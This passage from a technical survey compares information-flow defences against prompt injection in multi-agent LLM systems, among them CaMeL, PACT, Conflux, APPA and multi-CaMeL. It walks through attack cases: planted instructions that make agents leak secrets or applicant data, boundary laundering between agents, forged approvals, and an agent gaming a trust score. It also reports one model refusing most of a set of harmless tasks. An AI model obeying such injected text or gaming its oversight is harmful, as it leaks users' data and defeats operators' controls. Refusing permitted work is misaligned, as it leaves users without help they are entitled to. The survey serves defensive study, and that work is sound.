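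CaMeL did worse still on *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended tasks in which some of the instructions the agent encounters are helpful. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), no attack succeeded there with any model tested, but CaMeL didn't complete any tasks either. *AutoDojo* counts 18 of the 60 tasks as fully specified by the user's request, and CaMeL should be able to plan at least some of those in advance, so its zero utility probably reflects the setup as well as the design. *AutoDojo* didn't repeat the test because CaMeL would need extensive policies written for each suite.

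Both designs also use more tokens than an undefended agent. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted them to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and found a token overhead of 1.88 times for the CaMeL version and 29.6 times for the FIDES version. The FIDES version calls the planner at every step with the full history, while the CaMeL version calls it once.

### Which tasks fail

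Some of the losses come from the model's mistakes. Costa and colleagues found that in the tasks FIDES failed with GPT-4o, the planner sometimes confused variable names or called a tool it didn't need. In one Slack task, it fetched a list of channels even though the user had already named the right one, and the list made the conversation untrusted. Better planners make fewer such mistakes. In the travel suite, replacing GPT-4o with o1, both now old models, raised utility from 41% to 68%.

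A better planner helps less when the action depends on the data. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if the same sequence of tool calls and a final answer can solve it whatever the data contains. Summarising the supplier's page for the manager is data independent, because the steps are the same for every page. They classify 77 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as data independent, including 51 that need a quarantined model to process text. The other 20 tasks are data dependent, and 16 of them are in the banking and Slack suites.

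Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. The planner has to open the file, which makes the conversation untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment. The user sees a failed task, but the policy is working as intended. The file could contain an attacker's account number, and the software can't recognise one from the user's request to follow the file.

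One banking task succeeded even though Costa and colleagues expected the policy to block it. The user asked for a password change if there had been a suspicious transaction. The planner judged a large payment suspicious from the trusted amounts and dates, without opening the untrusted subject lines. The conversation therefore stayed trusted, and the policy allowed the planner to change the password. But a planner that leaves evidence unread to keep its permissions may make worse decisions.

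### PerMIT and the exact value

Asking the user is one way to let a blocked task continue. *PerMIT* applies this to long-term memory. It treats data as trusted only if the user typed it or confirmed it at a checkpoint that shows the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction.

Suppose an old note in memory contains the supplier's email address. A quarantined model may search the note, but the agent with the tools gets only an opaque handle, much like a variable name in the Dual LLM pattern. When the agent tries to send an email to the supplier, the gate shows the user the address. If the user accepts, the agent may reuse the address with the email tool without asking, but the user must confirm it again before the agent can use it with a different sensitive tool.

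*PerMIT* proves that every argument of a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or an exact value that the user has confirmed for that tool. A further theorem compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, that start in the same state and receive the same typed input but may have entirely different untrusted memories. With randomness and timing also held fixed,

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

DT is the record of everything the system displayed and every decision made at the gate. Beh is everything the agent with the tools did, including its calls and replies. Untrusted memory can therefore influence that agent only through something the system displayed. The proofs assume that the software labels sources correctly, never alters stored entries and displays them faithfully. A proof-checking program has verified the theorems for a single user.

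The tags make a confirmation narrower than a simple change from untrusted to trusted, but it is still quite broad because it isn't limited to a particular task, purpose, time or combination of arguments. A user might confirm the supplier's address for one email and the text of a contract for another to a lawyer. The agent could then send the contract to the supplier without asking again.

The proof also doesn't establish whether the user should have accepted the value, and *PerMIT* lets a language model make that decision. No attack succeeded in its tests on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which planted text has no effect until a later session, even with lightweight models as verifiers. But an attacker may be able to deceive such a verifier, as with a Validator that endorses its own inputs. *PerMIT* also lets confirmations from different users accumulate until an entry no longer needs a new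 one. In trials with up to 90 agents, none of the direct injections tested gained this status.

### From research to products

The survey by Wang and colleagues found eight academic designs for trust labels but no equivalent in the 21 production systems, which mostly rely on people instead. Sixteen let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 ask for approval while the agent is running, and 14 accept written rules. The survey sometimes describes the missing labels as a user-facing feature and sometimes says that nobody has deployed them at all. These claims differ because software can check labels without showing them to the user.

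Microsoft has since taken the labels beyond research prototypes. In June 2026, its documentation described FIDES as an experimental part of the core package of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. FIDES was available only in Python, and developers had to switch it on. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* also describes experimental support in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent. This doesn't show that many people use the labels.

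The Agent Framework version has two integrity levels and three confidentiality levels (public, private and user identity). In the documentation's example, an agent handles bug reports, one of which contains a fake system message telling the agent to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a public comment. The agent may follow this instruction and read the file, which changes its conversation's confidentiality level to private. If it then tries to post the comment, the software refuses or asks a person to approve it, because the comment tool accepts only public material.

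By default, the framework hides untrusted results in variables. If a developer turns this off and the agent reads one untrusted report, the rest of the run normally counts as untrusted, and Microsoft lists this as a limitation. The developer can also have a person approve blocked actions, but people who get too many requests may approve them without looking.

### What two levels cannot distinguish

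With correct labels and a check on the right arguments, two levels can stop a stranger's text from choosing a tool, a recipient or an account number. But they can't mark a source as trusted for one purpose and not for another, because anything labelled trusted meets every tool's requirement for trusted data.

One AgentDojo workspace task involves finding a password reset link in the user's mailbox. FIDES failed it because its labels didn't distinguish between senders, so a genuine link and a stranger's were equally untrusted. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, and a system could use that to label messages from a known company as trusted, which would let the agent return the right link. But if the label covered the whole message, the contents of the company's emails could also determine who receives the user's documents, since the email tool would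 receive the same label as it does with the user's own request.

GitHub's labels raise the same problem. In the version Microsoft describes, GitHub's server marks files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. This is easy to apply and stops strangers from steering the agent through public bug reports. But every issue in a private repository is marked as trusted, whether it was written by the owner or by anyone else with access, and even if it includes a stranger's text that a colleague pasted in. Microsoft says finer labels would help where a tool's result mixes data from several sources. For the private repository, the label would also have to record who wrote the text and which actions that person may influence.

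## What do finer labels add?

GitHub applies one label to a whole issue, regardless of who wrote it, and the label has the same effect on every tool. Researchers have refined labels in all three respects, and some have also added levels or numerical scores. They have most thoroughly tested labelling smaller units and checking each argument of a tool call separately.

### A requirement for each argument

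Text from the supplier's page may go in the body of the email but must not determine its recipient. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* presents PACT, a monitor that enforces this distinction by checking each tool call just before it runs. PACT gives every argument one of six roles, and the role determines how trusted the argument's value must be.

| Role | Examples | Default requirement |
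|---|---|---|
| Target | Recipient, web address, file path, account | USER or higher |
| Command | Shell command, query that changes data | USER or TRUSTED, depending on the tool |
| Credential | Password, access key | TRUSTED |
| Content | Message body, summary, quoted text | EXTERNAL is enough |
| Selector | Search filter, object identifier | Depends on the tool |
| Control | Switch that allows overwriting | A cautious default |

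The trust levels form a ladder much like the earlier one:

EXTERNAL < TOOL_OUTPUT < USER < TRUSTED

TRUSTED covers constants that the surrounding software supplies. By the earlier count of the labels a pipeline needs, three levels would be enough for the first four roles, because only the USER and TRUSTED requirements exclude any data. TOOL_OUTPUT needs its own level only if some selector or switch requires it.

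Each value v carries a tag with three parts: the set of sources that contributed to it, O(v), its trust level, τ(v), and a set of conditions that someone still has to meet, B(v). When an agent combines two values, PACT merges their tags:

merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩

The result keeps all the sources and all the open conditions, and takes the lower trust level. Before a call, the monitor checks three things for each argument i:

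τ(vᵢ) ≥ τᵢᵐⁱⁿ

O(vᵢ) ∩ Fᵢ = ∅

B(vᵢ) ∪ Rᵢ ⊆ Discharged

Here τᵢᵐⁱⁿ is the required trust level, Fᵢ is the set of forbidden sources, Rᵢ is the set of any further conditions for that argument, and "Discharged" is the set of conditions already met. If any check fails, PACT blocks the whole call unless the tool's rules provide for a certified exception. In the supplier case, the manager's address passes as a target because it came from the user, while an address from the page fails. The summary passes as content.

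### Two emails that look the same

A monitor that makes a single decision about the whole call can't get both of these emails right:

| | Source of the recipient | Source of the body |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate email | User | Supplier's page |
| Hijacked email | Supplier's page | Supplier's page |

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* proves this for any monitor that sets one threshold for a call and refuses it when an argument falls below. Both bodies are EXTERNAL. If the threshold is higher than that, the monitor refuses both emails and the user's task fails. Otherwise, it allows both and the attacker gets the email. Adding levels to the ladder wouldn't help, because the two calls have the same meet:

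USER ∧ EXTERNAL = EXTERNAL ∧ EXTERNAL = EXTERNAL

The paper says FIDES and CaMeL have this weakness, but that is hard to reconcile with their designs. CaMeL's policies receive each tool argument along with its sources, and a FIDES policy can require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message body. The proof applies to the two systems only if the operator's policies ignore the tool arguments, as the FIDES policies did in Microsoft's AgentDojo tests.

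### PACT with correct labels

To test the rule separately from the labelling, the researchers gave PACT correct labels in 17 scenarios involving email, files, code and calendars. PACT allowed every legitimate action and blocked every attack. Their version of FIDES blocked three legitimate actions and missed five attacks, while their version of CaMeL blocked every attack but also six legitimate actions. They wrote both versions to compare ways of checking calls, not to reproduce the full systems, so the comparison is weak evidence about the originals.

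They also ran PACT at four levels of precision:

| What PACT checks | Utility | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Every argument must be TRUSTED | 8.3% | 100% |
| One threshold for all arguments of a capability | 58.3% | 100% |
| A requirement for each argument's role | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with certified exceptions | 100% | 100% |

Finer checks improved utility and had no effect on security, because the coarser checks erred by refusing too much. The cautious designer in the four-source example also gave up utility for security.

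A perfect score was almost guaranteed, since the labels were correct and the requirements matched what the test counted as an attack. PACT also made no mistakes in 180 further tests, including 30 attacks that the researchers generated after they finalized the requirements. These results confirm that PACT follows its rule, but they don't show how well it works when it has to find the labels itself.

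### PACT on AgentDojo

On AgentDojo, PACT had to work out the roles and sources automatically. The table gives the percentage of the 97 legitimate tasks that each model completed. The last column converts the reported security percentages into numbers of attacks.

| Model | No defence | CaMeL version | PACT | Attacks that succeeded with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6 | 11.3 | 18.6 | 2 of 27 |
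| Qwen-plus | 60.8 | 29.9 | 45.4 | 3 of 27 |
| Qwen-max | 46.4 | 29.9 | 38.1 | 1 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4 | 28.9 | 42.3 | 1 of 27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8 | 30.9 | 46.4 | 3 of 27 |

PACT's task completion rate was 8 to 16 percentage points higher than the CaMeL version's on every model except Qwen-turbo. It was 2 to 15 points lower than the rate with no defence.

The security results are much less informative. The tests used AgentDojo's 27 attacker goals rather than the several hundred pairings of goals and user tasks, and at most three attacks succeeded even with no defence. The results table gives PACT 100% security on all five models, but the paper's text gives 96.3% for Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus, a difference of one successful attack on each.

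The researchers also removed parts of PACT to see which ones mattered. In a controlled test, removing roles reduced utility from 100% to 40% and left security at 100%. The effect was small on AgentDojo. Requiring USER for every argument gave 14.4% utility and 100% security, while accepting EXTERNAL for every argument gave 18.6% and 92.6%. PACT with roles scored 18.6% and 96.3%. It therefore completed four more tasks than the strict version and stopped one more attack than the lenient one.

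In the controlled test, PACT's security also fell to 80% when it did not retain the sources of data from earlier steps, while utility stayed at 100%. Suppose one tool reformats text from the supplier's page and another uses the result. PACT may label the reformatted text TOOL_OUTPUT, a higher trust level than the page's. But the text's set of sources still includes the page, so a rule that forbids the page can block the text.

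Here the finer record makes up for a label that is too high. The case for containment requires an output's label to be no higher than the meet of the labels of everything that influenced it. Under that rule, the reformatted text would have stayed at EXTERNAL, and an ordinary trust check could have blocked it without a record of which page it came from.

### When software guesses the labels

PACT infers roles from the names and descriptions of a tool's arguments. An argument called "recipient" becomes a target and one called "summary" becomes content. "Query" is harder to classify, because it might be a search phrase in one tool and a command that deletes records in another. To find a value's source, PACT first looks for an exact match with something the user or a tool supplied. It then tries rules for common transformations, and uses a language model for values it still can't trace. If the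 source of a sensitive argument remains unclear, PACT assumes low trust.

PACT assigned 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of sources correctly in a test on 20 real tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to agents. If the two kinds of error were independent, PACT would get both the role and the source right for only about 67% of arguments.

Treating a target as content lets an attacker choose the target, whereas the opposite error blocks legitimate work. In a simulation, PACT kept 88% security when it assigned half the roles wrongly at random, with some general safeguards switched on. When it treated every target as content, security fell to 40%. A consistent error about one kind of argument may therefore be more dangerous than a larger number of scattered errors.

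Exact matching also misses cases where external data affects which value the agent chooses. For example, the supplier's prices might determine whether the manager or the finance director gets the summary. Both addresses appear in the user's request, so PACT's matching procedure would label either one USER. A label on the whole conversation would have dropped to EXTERNAL when the agent read the prices, so finer labels can miss an influence that a coarser one would record.

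PACT also does not cover attacks that get the model to call a dangerous tool with trusted arguments, or harmful text in places where EXTERNAL data is allowed. Within these limits, PACT blocked all 13 observed attacks and none of the 267 legitimate calls in its first practical trial, which covered 280 calls over seven days. Setting up the contracts took 75 minutes.

### Permission from everyone involved

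Conflux, the system that labels data with the people and agents behind it, refines a different part of the label. Its authority rule takes permissions from the access-control system that an organisation already has, which records who may do what. For a set X of principals who influenced an action, the permitted actions are

Permitted(X) = { a : every u in X has permission for a }

This is the low-water-mark policy with permissions instead of levels. The meet is the set of permissions that everyone has, so a person can be trusted for one action but not another.

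Buckley and Schroeder de Witt illustrate the rule with two employees. Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with the status given in a report by Ben. Ava has chosen the tool and the customer, and Ben's report supplies only the new status. Both have influenced the update, so Conflux allows it only if both have permission to make such updates. If only Ava has permission, the update fails even though she could have made it herself. It also fails if only Ben does, so Ava can't use his report to make an update she isn't permitted to make.

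PACT might treat the same case differently. If it classed the status as content, Ben's report could supply the status regardless of Ben's permissions. PACT would then complete more of Ava's work, but its ladder couldn't express a rule that lets Ben set the status of some customers and a colleague set the status of others.

Conflux's basic rule has the opposite gap. It applies to the action as a whole, so if Ben may update customer records, the rule doesn't stop his report from changing which record the agent updates. To prevent this, Buckley and Schroeder de Witt add a separate check on the action's arguments, which can refuse actions the basic rule allows but can't allow actions it refuses.

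The rule also makes the order of work important. Suppose an agent needs one colleague's note to order stock and another's to change a rota, and neither colleague may do the other's task. If the agent reads both notes first, it can do neither task. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest reading one note and acting on it before reading the other. But the agent's list of influences never shrinks, so the first colleague would still be on it during the second task. The agent would have to handle the tasks in separate contexts. Changing the order doesn't help if a single action needs both notes.

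How precisely the software identifies authors makes a large difference. In 351 symbolic test cases, with no language model involved, Buckley and Schroeder de Witt compared three ways of deciding whose permission to check:

| Whose permission counts | Average number of people | Secure tasks completed | Vulnerable executions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the person making the request | 1.00 | 208 of 208 | 48 of 48 |
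| Everyone who might have written the data | 8.62 | 173 of 208 | 0 of 48 |
| Everyone who actually contributed | 3.08 | 208 of 208 | 0 of 48 |

If the software has only a list of who could have edited a document, it has to check people who never did, and 35 tasks fail unnecessarily. Recording the actual contributors lets those tasks succeed without letting an attack through. As with PACT, the finer information improves utility because the coarser version was already cautious. An organisation that previously checked only the requester would also gain security, but from checking the other contributors at all rather than from the finer labels.

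There is no comparable evidence from working agents. Conflux's AgentDojo runs were read-only, so the agents took no consequential actions and the runs can't show whether the rule stops attacks or how much useful work it prevents. The confinement theorem also assumes that the software records every influence. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt give the example of an attacker who controls a message gateway, forwards one honest employee's message and withholds another's. The label names the employee whose message arrived but not the attacker.

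### Readers, trust and unknown labels

*APPA* labels data with a set of permitted readers and a trust level, and these labels combine like those in the earlier product lattice. Suppose a trusted salary file is readable only by Ana and Bo, and a suspicious web page is readable by Ana, Bo and Carla. A summary of both gets the label ({Ana, Bo}, suspicious). The agent can't send the summary to Carla because she isn't allowed to read the salary file, and can't use it for an action that requires trusted data because the web page is suspicious. With n readers and two trust levels there are 2 × 2ⁿ possible labels, but the label on an agent's work can become more restrictive at most n + 1 times, because each change removes at least one reader or lowers the trust level.

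Most of these labels differ only in who may see the data, so against prompt injection they are no finer than the two trust levels.

A more practical addition is a way to leave a label unknown. A company may have hundreds of tools and no record of how far to trust their output. Marking it all trusted would be unsafe, and marking it all suspicious would block a lot of work. *APPA* doesn't place unknown anywhere between the two. It keeps the known part of the label and a separate list of sources that nobody has labelled yet:

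(known label, unlabelled sources)

The agent can keep working with the data until an action needs the missing label. A registered routine, called a cast, then assigns the label, which can't exceed a ceiling that the operator set in advance. If no cast applies, the action fails. The operator therefore has to label only the tools whose output reaches a sensitive action. This depends on keeping a record of the data's sources, because data marked suspicious from the start would lower the trust level of everything it was combined with, and the operator couldn't tell which tool was responsible.

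Before a call runs, *APPA* also checks the label the call would produce. In one example, a single tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone outside the company. The agent's label is still unrestricted before the call, so checking that label alone would allow the leak. Including the ledger's expected label in the check reveals the problem before the email is sent.

No attack succeeded against *APPA* in 1,320 trials with three current models. On Bench-Corp, a new set of 20 long office tasks, it completed 87% to 91% of them, depending on the model and prompt. Two configurations of FIDES completed 36% to 46%, and attacks succeeded in 26% to 35% of their trials. On AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks, the results were closer. With DeepSeek V4 Flash and standard prompting, both FIDES configurations completed more tasks than *APPA*, but a few attacks against FIDES succeeded.

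The comparison doesn't establish that *APPA*'s labels are better, because the FIDES policies contained no rules for Bench-Corp's exact recipients, required approvals or order of steps. Much of *APPA*'s utility also comes from helping the agent recover after a refusal. One feature suggests a permitted way to continue, and another lets a temporary copy of the agent read untrusted data and return only a fixed form. With GPT-5.6 Luna and the same labels, utility on Bench-Corp fell to 35.0% without the suggestions and to 56.5% without the temporary copies. No attack succeeded in either case.

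### Attributes on agents and tools

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* adds descriptive attributes instead of more levels. Its framework, SEAgent, gives each agent, tool and database a fixed set of security attributes and records the flow of information between them as a graph. The operator's rules allow a path through the graph, block it, or require the user's approval.

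In one of the paper's scenarios, a smart-home agent can read guests' messages and open the front door, and a guest leaves a message telling it to open the door. With SEAgent, an operator could write a rule that blocks any path from the message tool to the door tool, even if the text passes through several agents. SEAgent never needs to lower the attributes, because its graph records the history.

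The rule would still be too coarse to separate the owner's messages from the guests' if both came through the same tool, because a fixed attribute on that tool would cover both. The operator would need separate tools or a label on each message to let only the owner's messages open the door. Fixed attributes work best where trustworthy and untrustworthy sources already come through different tools.

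*Taming Various Privilege Escalation* reports that no attack on SEAgent succeeded in benchmarks covering planted instructions, poisoned databases, untrusted agents and confused deputies. SEAgent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent, while IsolateGPT, an earlier design that separates tools from one another, completed up to 34% fewer. The paper assumes that tools come from a trusted supplier and that agents misbehave only when an outsider's text prompts them, so the results don't cover malicious tools.

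### Trust earned by good behaviour

Some researchers replace levels with a continuous score. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, give each agent scores between 0 and 1 that depend on how it has behaved. An agent keeps a permission only while its scores stay above certain thresholds. Each score has the form

T = a / (a + b)

where a counts passed checks and b counts failed ones. At every step the software multiplies both counts by a number γ slightly below 1, so that old evidence fades. It then adds 1 to a for a pass, or a penalty ω to b for a failure. If an agent passes a fraction ρ of its checks over a long period, its score settles at

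T* = ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ))

With a 90% pass rate and a penalty of 3, the score is 0.75. It is below the pass rate because each failure counts three times.

An agent can game a score of this kind by behaving well until it has the permissions it wants. Nipu and colleagues anticipate this and keep five scores, for the reliability of the agent's claims, its behaviour, its adherence to its role, its social accountability and its compliance with institutional rules. A low score for reliability reduces the others:

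effective T_ℓ = T_ℓ × ∏ₖ (1 − C_ℓₖ (1 − Tₖ)), for every k < ℓ

C_ℓₖ measures how strongly score ℓ depends on score k. The composite score then stays close to the lowest of the five, so an agent can't make up for false claims by being cooperative.

In one simulation, an agent turned malicious after 80 steps. It stayed cooperative, but the reliability of its claims fell from about 90% to 30%. The system withdrew the agent's permission an average of 3.1 steps later. The simulation modeled passing and failing checks numerically, with no language model or actual attacks.

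The speed of the withdrawal also calls for some caution. With the simulation's settings, a reliability score of 0.75 would still be around 0.7 after three steps of bad claims, well above the threshold of 0.55. The composite could fall below the threshold so quickly only if the other discounts had already brought it close, so an honest agent with the same record would also be close to losing its permission.

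More importantly, the defence assumes that each check is informative, so at least one must detect a change in the agent's behaviour. An agent that passes every check and then makes one fraudulent payment keeps its permission until the payment has gone through. An honest Researcher with a spotless record can also summarise a supplier's page that someone hacked that morning, and its score measures the Researcher's past conduct, not the page's origin.

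Scores could still help an operator decide which agents to watch or replace. But the containment argument assumes that only an authority the attacker can't steer may raise a trust label. Using scores as trust labels conflicts with that assumption, because a patient attacker can raise them.

### Levels that the model has to respect

All the systems above compare labels with software outside the model, and software can compare twelve levels as easily as two. Another approach is to tell the model how much authority each message has and train it to respect that order of authority. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) describes this instruction hierarchy as a rule for which instruction prevails when sources of different priority conflict.

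The idea goes back to 2024, when Wallace and colleagues ranked system messages above user messages and user messages above tool outputs, according to *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026). Willison's *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* reports an early test by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who found that training on this ranking had little effect on common injections. Rehberger advised against relying on system instructions alone to protect data or control sensitive tools.

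AI labs now use more detailed rankings of instructions. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), OpenAI's published rules for its models rank root instructions first, then system, developer and user instructions, and give tool outputs no authority by default. Anthropic has a related ranking for Claude but doesn't apply it strictly.

Training has also improved. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between system, developer, user and tool instructions. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust* explains that the tasks were kept simple and graded by short scripts so that a model couldn't do well just by refusing everything, or fail because the task itself was hard.

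Four ranks may not be enough for an agent that takes instructions from several colleagues, tools and configuration files. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models with up to 12 ranks on 853 tasks, covering programming and ordinary instructions for agents. The researchers gave each instruction a numbered privilege and told the model to follow the one with the smaller number when two conflicted. In a programming task, for example, one instruction might ask for tabs and another for four spaces.

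The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 42.7% of the tasks correctly, and GPT-5.4 completed 39.4%. OpenAI had reported over 99% for the earlier GPT-5 on tests with two levels. A model failed a task if it broke even one of the instructions that should have prevailed, but Zhang and colleagues still estimate that at least about 80% was achievable. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

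Zhang and colleagues found that models followed instructions less accurately in programming tasks as the number of tiers rose from 6 to 8 to 12, even though the number of instructions they had to satisfy stayed the same. Between the easiest and hardest versions, accuracy fell by 6.8 percentage points for the small model Qwen3.5-9B and by 24.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the number of conflicts between instructions also rose, from none with 6 tiers to four with 8 and as many as eleven with 12. The experiment therefore shows that models struggle with many-tiered conflicts, but it can't separate the effect of the tiers from that of the conflicts.

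The models were also sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the ranks with scores in which the larger number wins, accuracy on the programming tasks fell by 8.4 points for GPT-5.4 and 8.0 for Claude Opus 4.6. When they shifted the scores by up to three without changing their order, at least 8% of the tasks changed between pass and fail for five of the six models. More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the programming tasks from 15.5% to 60.9%, which is still far from reliable.

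Even a model that followed the ranking perfectly could send the supplier email to the wrong person. If the user hasn't specified an address and the page presents one as a fact, no instructions conflict, so the ranking doesn't apply. Zhang and colleagues didn't test disguised attacks either. They note that an attacker could copy the tags to give a malicious instruction a high privilege, but leave that problem to future research.

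## If every agent is protected, is the pipeline protected?

CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans an agent's work. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that running CaMeL in every agent doesn't make a pipeline safe, because one agent's data can become the next agent's instructions.

### An attack on three CaMeL agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues studied systems in which agents call one another as tools. A parent agent sends a message to a child agent and gets a result back, and the child treats the parent as its user. In their example, an Orchestrator has two child agents: an SQL Agent, which can query a database, and a Notification Agent, which can send emails and Slack messages. The user asks the Orchestrator to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. The database contains an instruction, planted by an attacker, to email the applicants'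 details to an outside address.

Each agent's planner writes a program before it sees any data. A simplified version of the Orchestrator's program is:

```
info = sql_agent("Get all job applicant records")
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise these records", info)
notification_agent("Send this summary to Julie on Slack: " + summary)
```

The planners of the Orchestrator and the SQL Agent never receive the records, and they write the same programs whether or not the database contains the attack. But the last line pastes the summary into the message to the Notification Agent. That agent's planner treats the whole message, including the attacker's instruction, as its user's request and adds an email to its program. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the attack with GPT-5.2, the Notification Agent messaged Julie and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

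They call this boundary laundering. Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the argument for containment also depends on no source being labeled more trustworthy than it is. The Notification Agent violated this condition by treating a message that contained database text as if a trusted user had written it.

The agents ran without data policies, so only their fixed plans protected them. Policies might not have helped much, because the Notification Agent's planner copied the attacker's address and the applicants' details into its program as constants. An interpreter that treats the planner's code as trusted would have no basis for blocking either.

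Protecting each agent does stop some attacks. In OMNI-Leak, an earlier attack, text planted in public data gets an SQL agent to read a private database as well. The same agent reads the planted text and misbehaves, so CaMeL prevents the attack, which failed in all five trials.

### Keeping instructions and data apart

Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that their example generalizes. Suppose a system has at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, and users can make any agent put the result of one call into the message of another. Then some request will let untrusted data change an agent's plan. If the agent with the untrusted tool has a child, it can put the tool's output in a message to the child. If it has a parent instead, the parent can call it once to get the output, then call it again with that output in the message. The proof doesn't show that every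 request is dangerous.

For the protection of single agents to carry over to the whole system, then, tool output must never enter the part of a message that the next planner reads. Peters-Gill and colleagues enforce this with multi-CaMeL, a protocol that splits each message in two:

```
notification_agent(
    message="Send the summary to Julie on Slack",
    variables={"summary": summary})
```

The child's planner reads the first part. It can pass the variable to a tool but can't see the variable's contents. The interpreter refuses a call if it finds that tool output influenced the first part, and it preserves the provenance of variables passed between agents. The user's request then fixes every agent's plan, although untrusted data can still determine which existing branches the agents take. In the supplier pipeline, the manager's address would go in the first part because the user supplied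 it, and the summary would go in the second.

To test the protocol, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo, which divides the tools in each AgentDojo suite among two to four subagents and adds an orchestrator. The table shows the percentage of 949 attacks that succeeded against each system and the percentage of 97 legitimate tasks that it completed when not under attack. "Separate" means every agent ran ordinary CaMeL.

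| Model | Attacks, no CaMeL | Attacks, separate | Attacks, multi-CaMeL | Tasks, no CaMeL | Tasks, separate | Tasks, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |

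Only about nine of the 4,745 attacks got past separate CaMeL agents, all by boundary laundering, and none got past multi-CaMeL. The gap may be more serious than it looks in this test, because AgentDojo's attacks target single agents, and an attacker who knew how the agents passed messages could target the boundaries between them.

With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, multi-CaMeL completed over a third fewer tasks than separate CaMeL agents did. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the extra loss of utility as modest, which is fair for Fable 5 but not for those two models. Fable 5's scores are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because they looked like a security test. With GPT-5.5, multi-CaMeL lost 20.6 percentage points of utility on a benchmark where no attack succeeded even without it. The extra loss was smaller on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance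 tasks designed for several agents, averaging 3.2 points.

Most of the failures under either version of CaMeL happened because the planner had committed to a program before seeing the data. Even some completed tasks are less useful than they look. In one, the user asks for feedback on two people's websites, and in the successful multi-CaMeL run that the paper prints, the planner wrote praise for both sites into the program before any agent had opened them.

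The protocol's interpreter inherits CaMeL's difficulty with implicit flows, so an untrusted condition could affect the first part of a message without the software detecting it. The security argument also depends on every agent having a single parent, so it doesn't yet cover agents that message one another freely or share a memory, as agents in many pipelines do.

### When the Validator has already failed

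Multi-CaMeL protects the planners from untrusted text. Safin and colleagues tested what happens if an agent goes wrong anyway. In three runs, each including 24 unsafe tasks that the Validator should have rejected, they replaced its review with forged approvals. The Judgment Bypass Rate was 100%, but the authorisation check in front of the Executor's tools kept the Unsafe Action Rate at 0%.

The authorisation has two parts. The Executor requires a signed token that is valid for one task and can be used only once, then checks a separate policy to see whether the proposed action is allowed on the resources involved. To test each part, Safin and colleagues gave the attacker the secret key for signing tokens and switched off one part at a time. Every unsafe action went through with only the token check, the same as with no defence, while none went through with only the policy check. They ran this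 comparison only once, but the result makes sense because an attacker with the key can sign anything.

The study doesn't show how well authorisation stops an injection that has persuaded a real Validator, because ordinary code forged the approvals, and the false approval planted in a document never led to an unsafe action anyway.

Safin and colleagues also added an Observer, a further call to the same model that removes false claims of approval before the Validator reads the Researcher's summary. The Observer reduced the share of legitimate tasks that the Validator wrongly blocked from 49.1% to 7.4%. But the Validator now approved 4.2% of the attacked unsafe tasks, or about three out of 72, up from none. The authorisation layer blocked all three. Safin and colleagues think the obvious forgery had made the Validator more likely to block any task, and that without the forgery it judged each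 task on its merits and made a few mistakes.

The policy checks the action and its resources, not where the data came from. In the supplier pipeline, a policy that allowed the Executor to email any address would let it email the attacker. To prevent this, the policy would have to list the permitted recipients or check the address's label.

### What a signature proves

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* reports that signatures alone reduced the success rate of injections between agents from 31% to 2.8% in its six-agent system for analysing financial documents. Every message carries a cryptographic signature and a record of the agents that contributed to it. The receiving agent verifies the signature and sets unsigned messages aside. According to the paper, this works because an injected instruction can't forge a valid signature.

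But an attacker who injects an instruction often doesn't need to forge a signature. If the supplier's page fools the Researcher, the Researcher writes the attacker's address in its summary, and its own software puts a genuine signature on the message. A hijacked agent is in much the same position as the attacker Safin and colleagues describe, who has the signing key.

The paper's own list of attacks includes this case. It tested four kinds of injection between agents:

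| Attack | Success rate without signing |
|---|---|
| A compromised agent puts instructions in its output | 36% |
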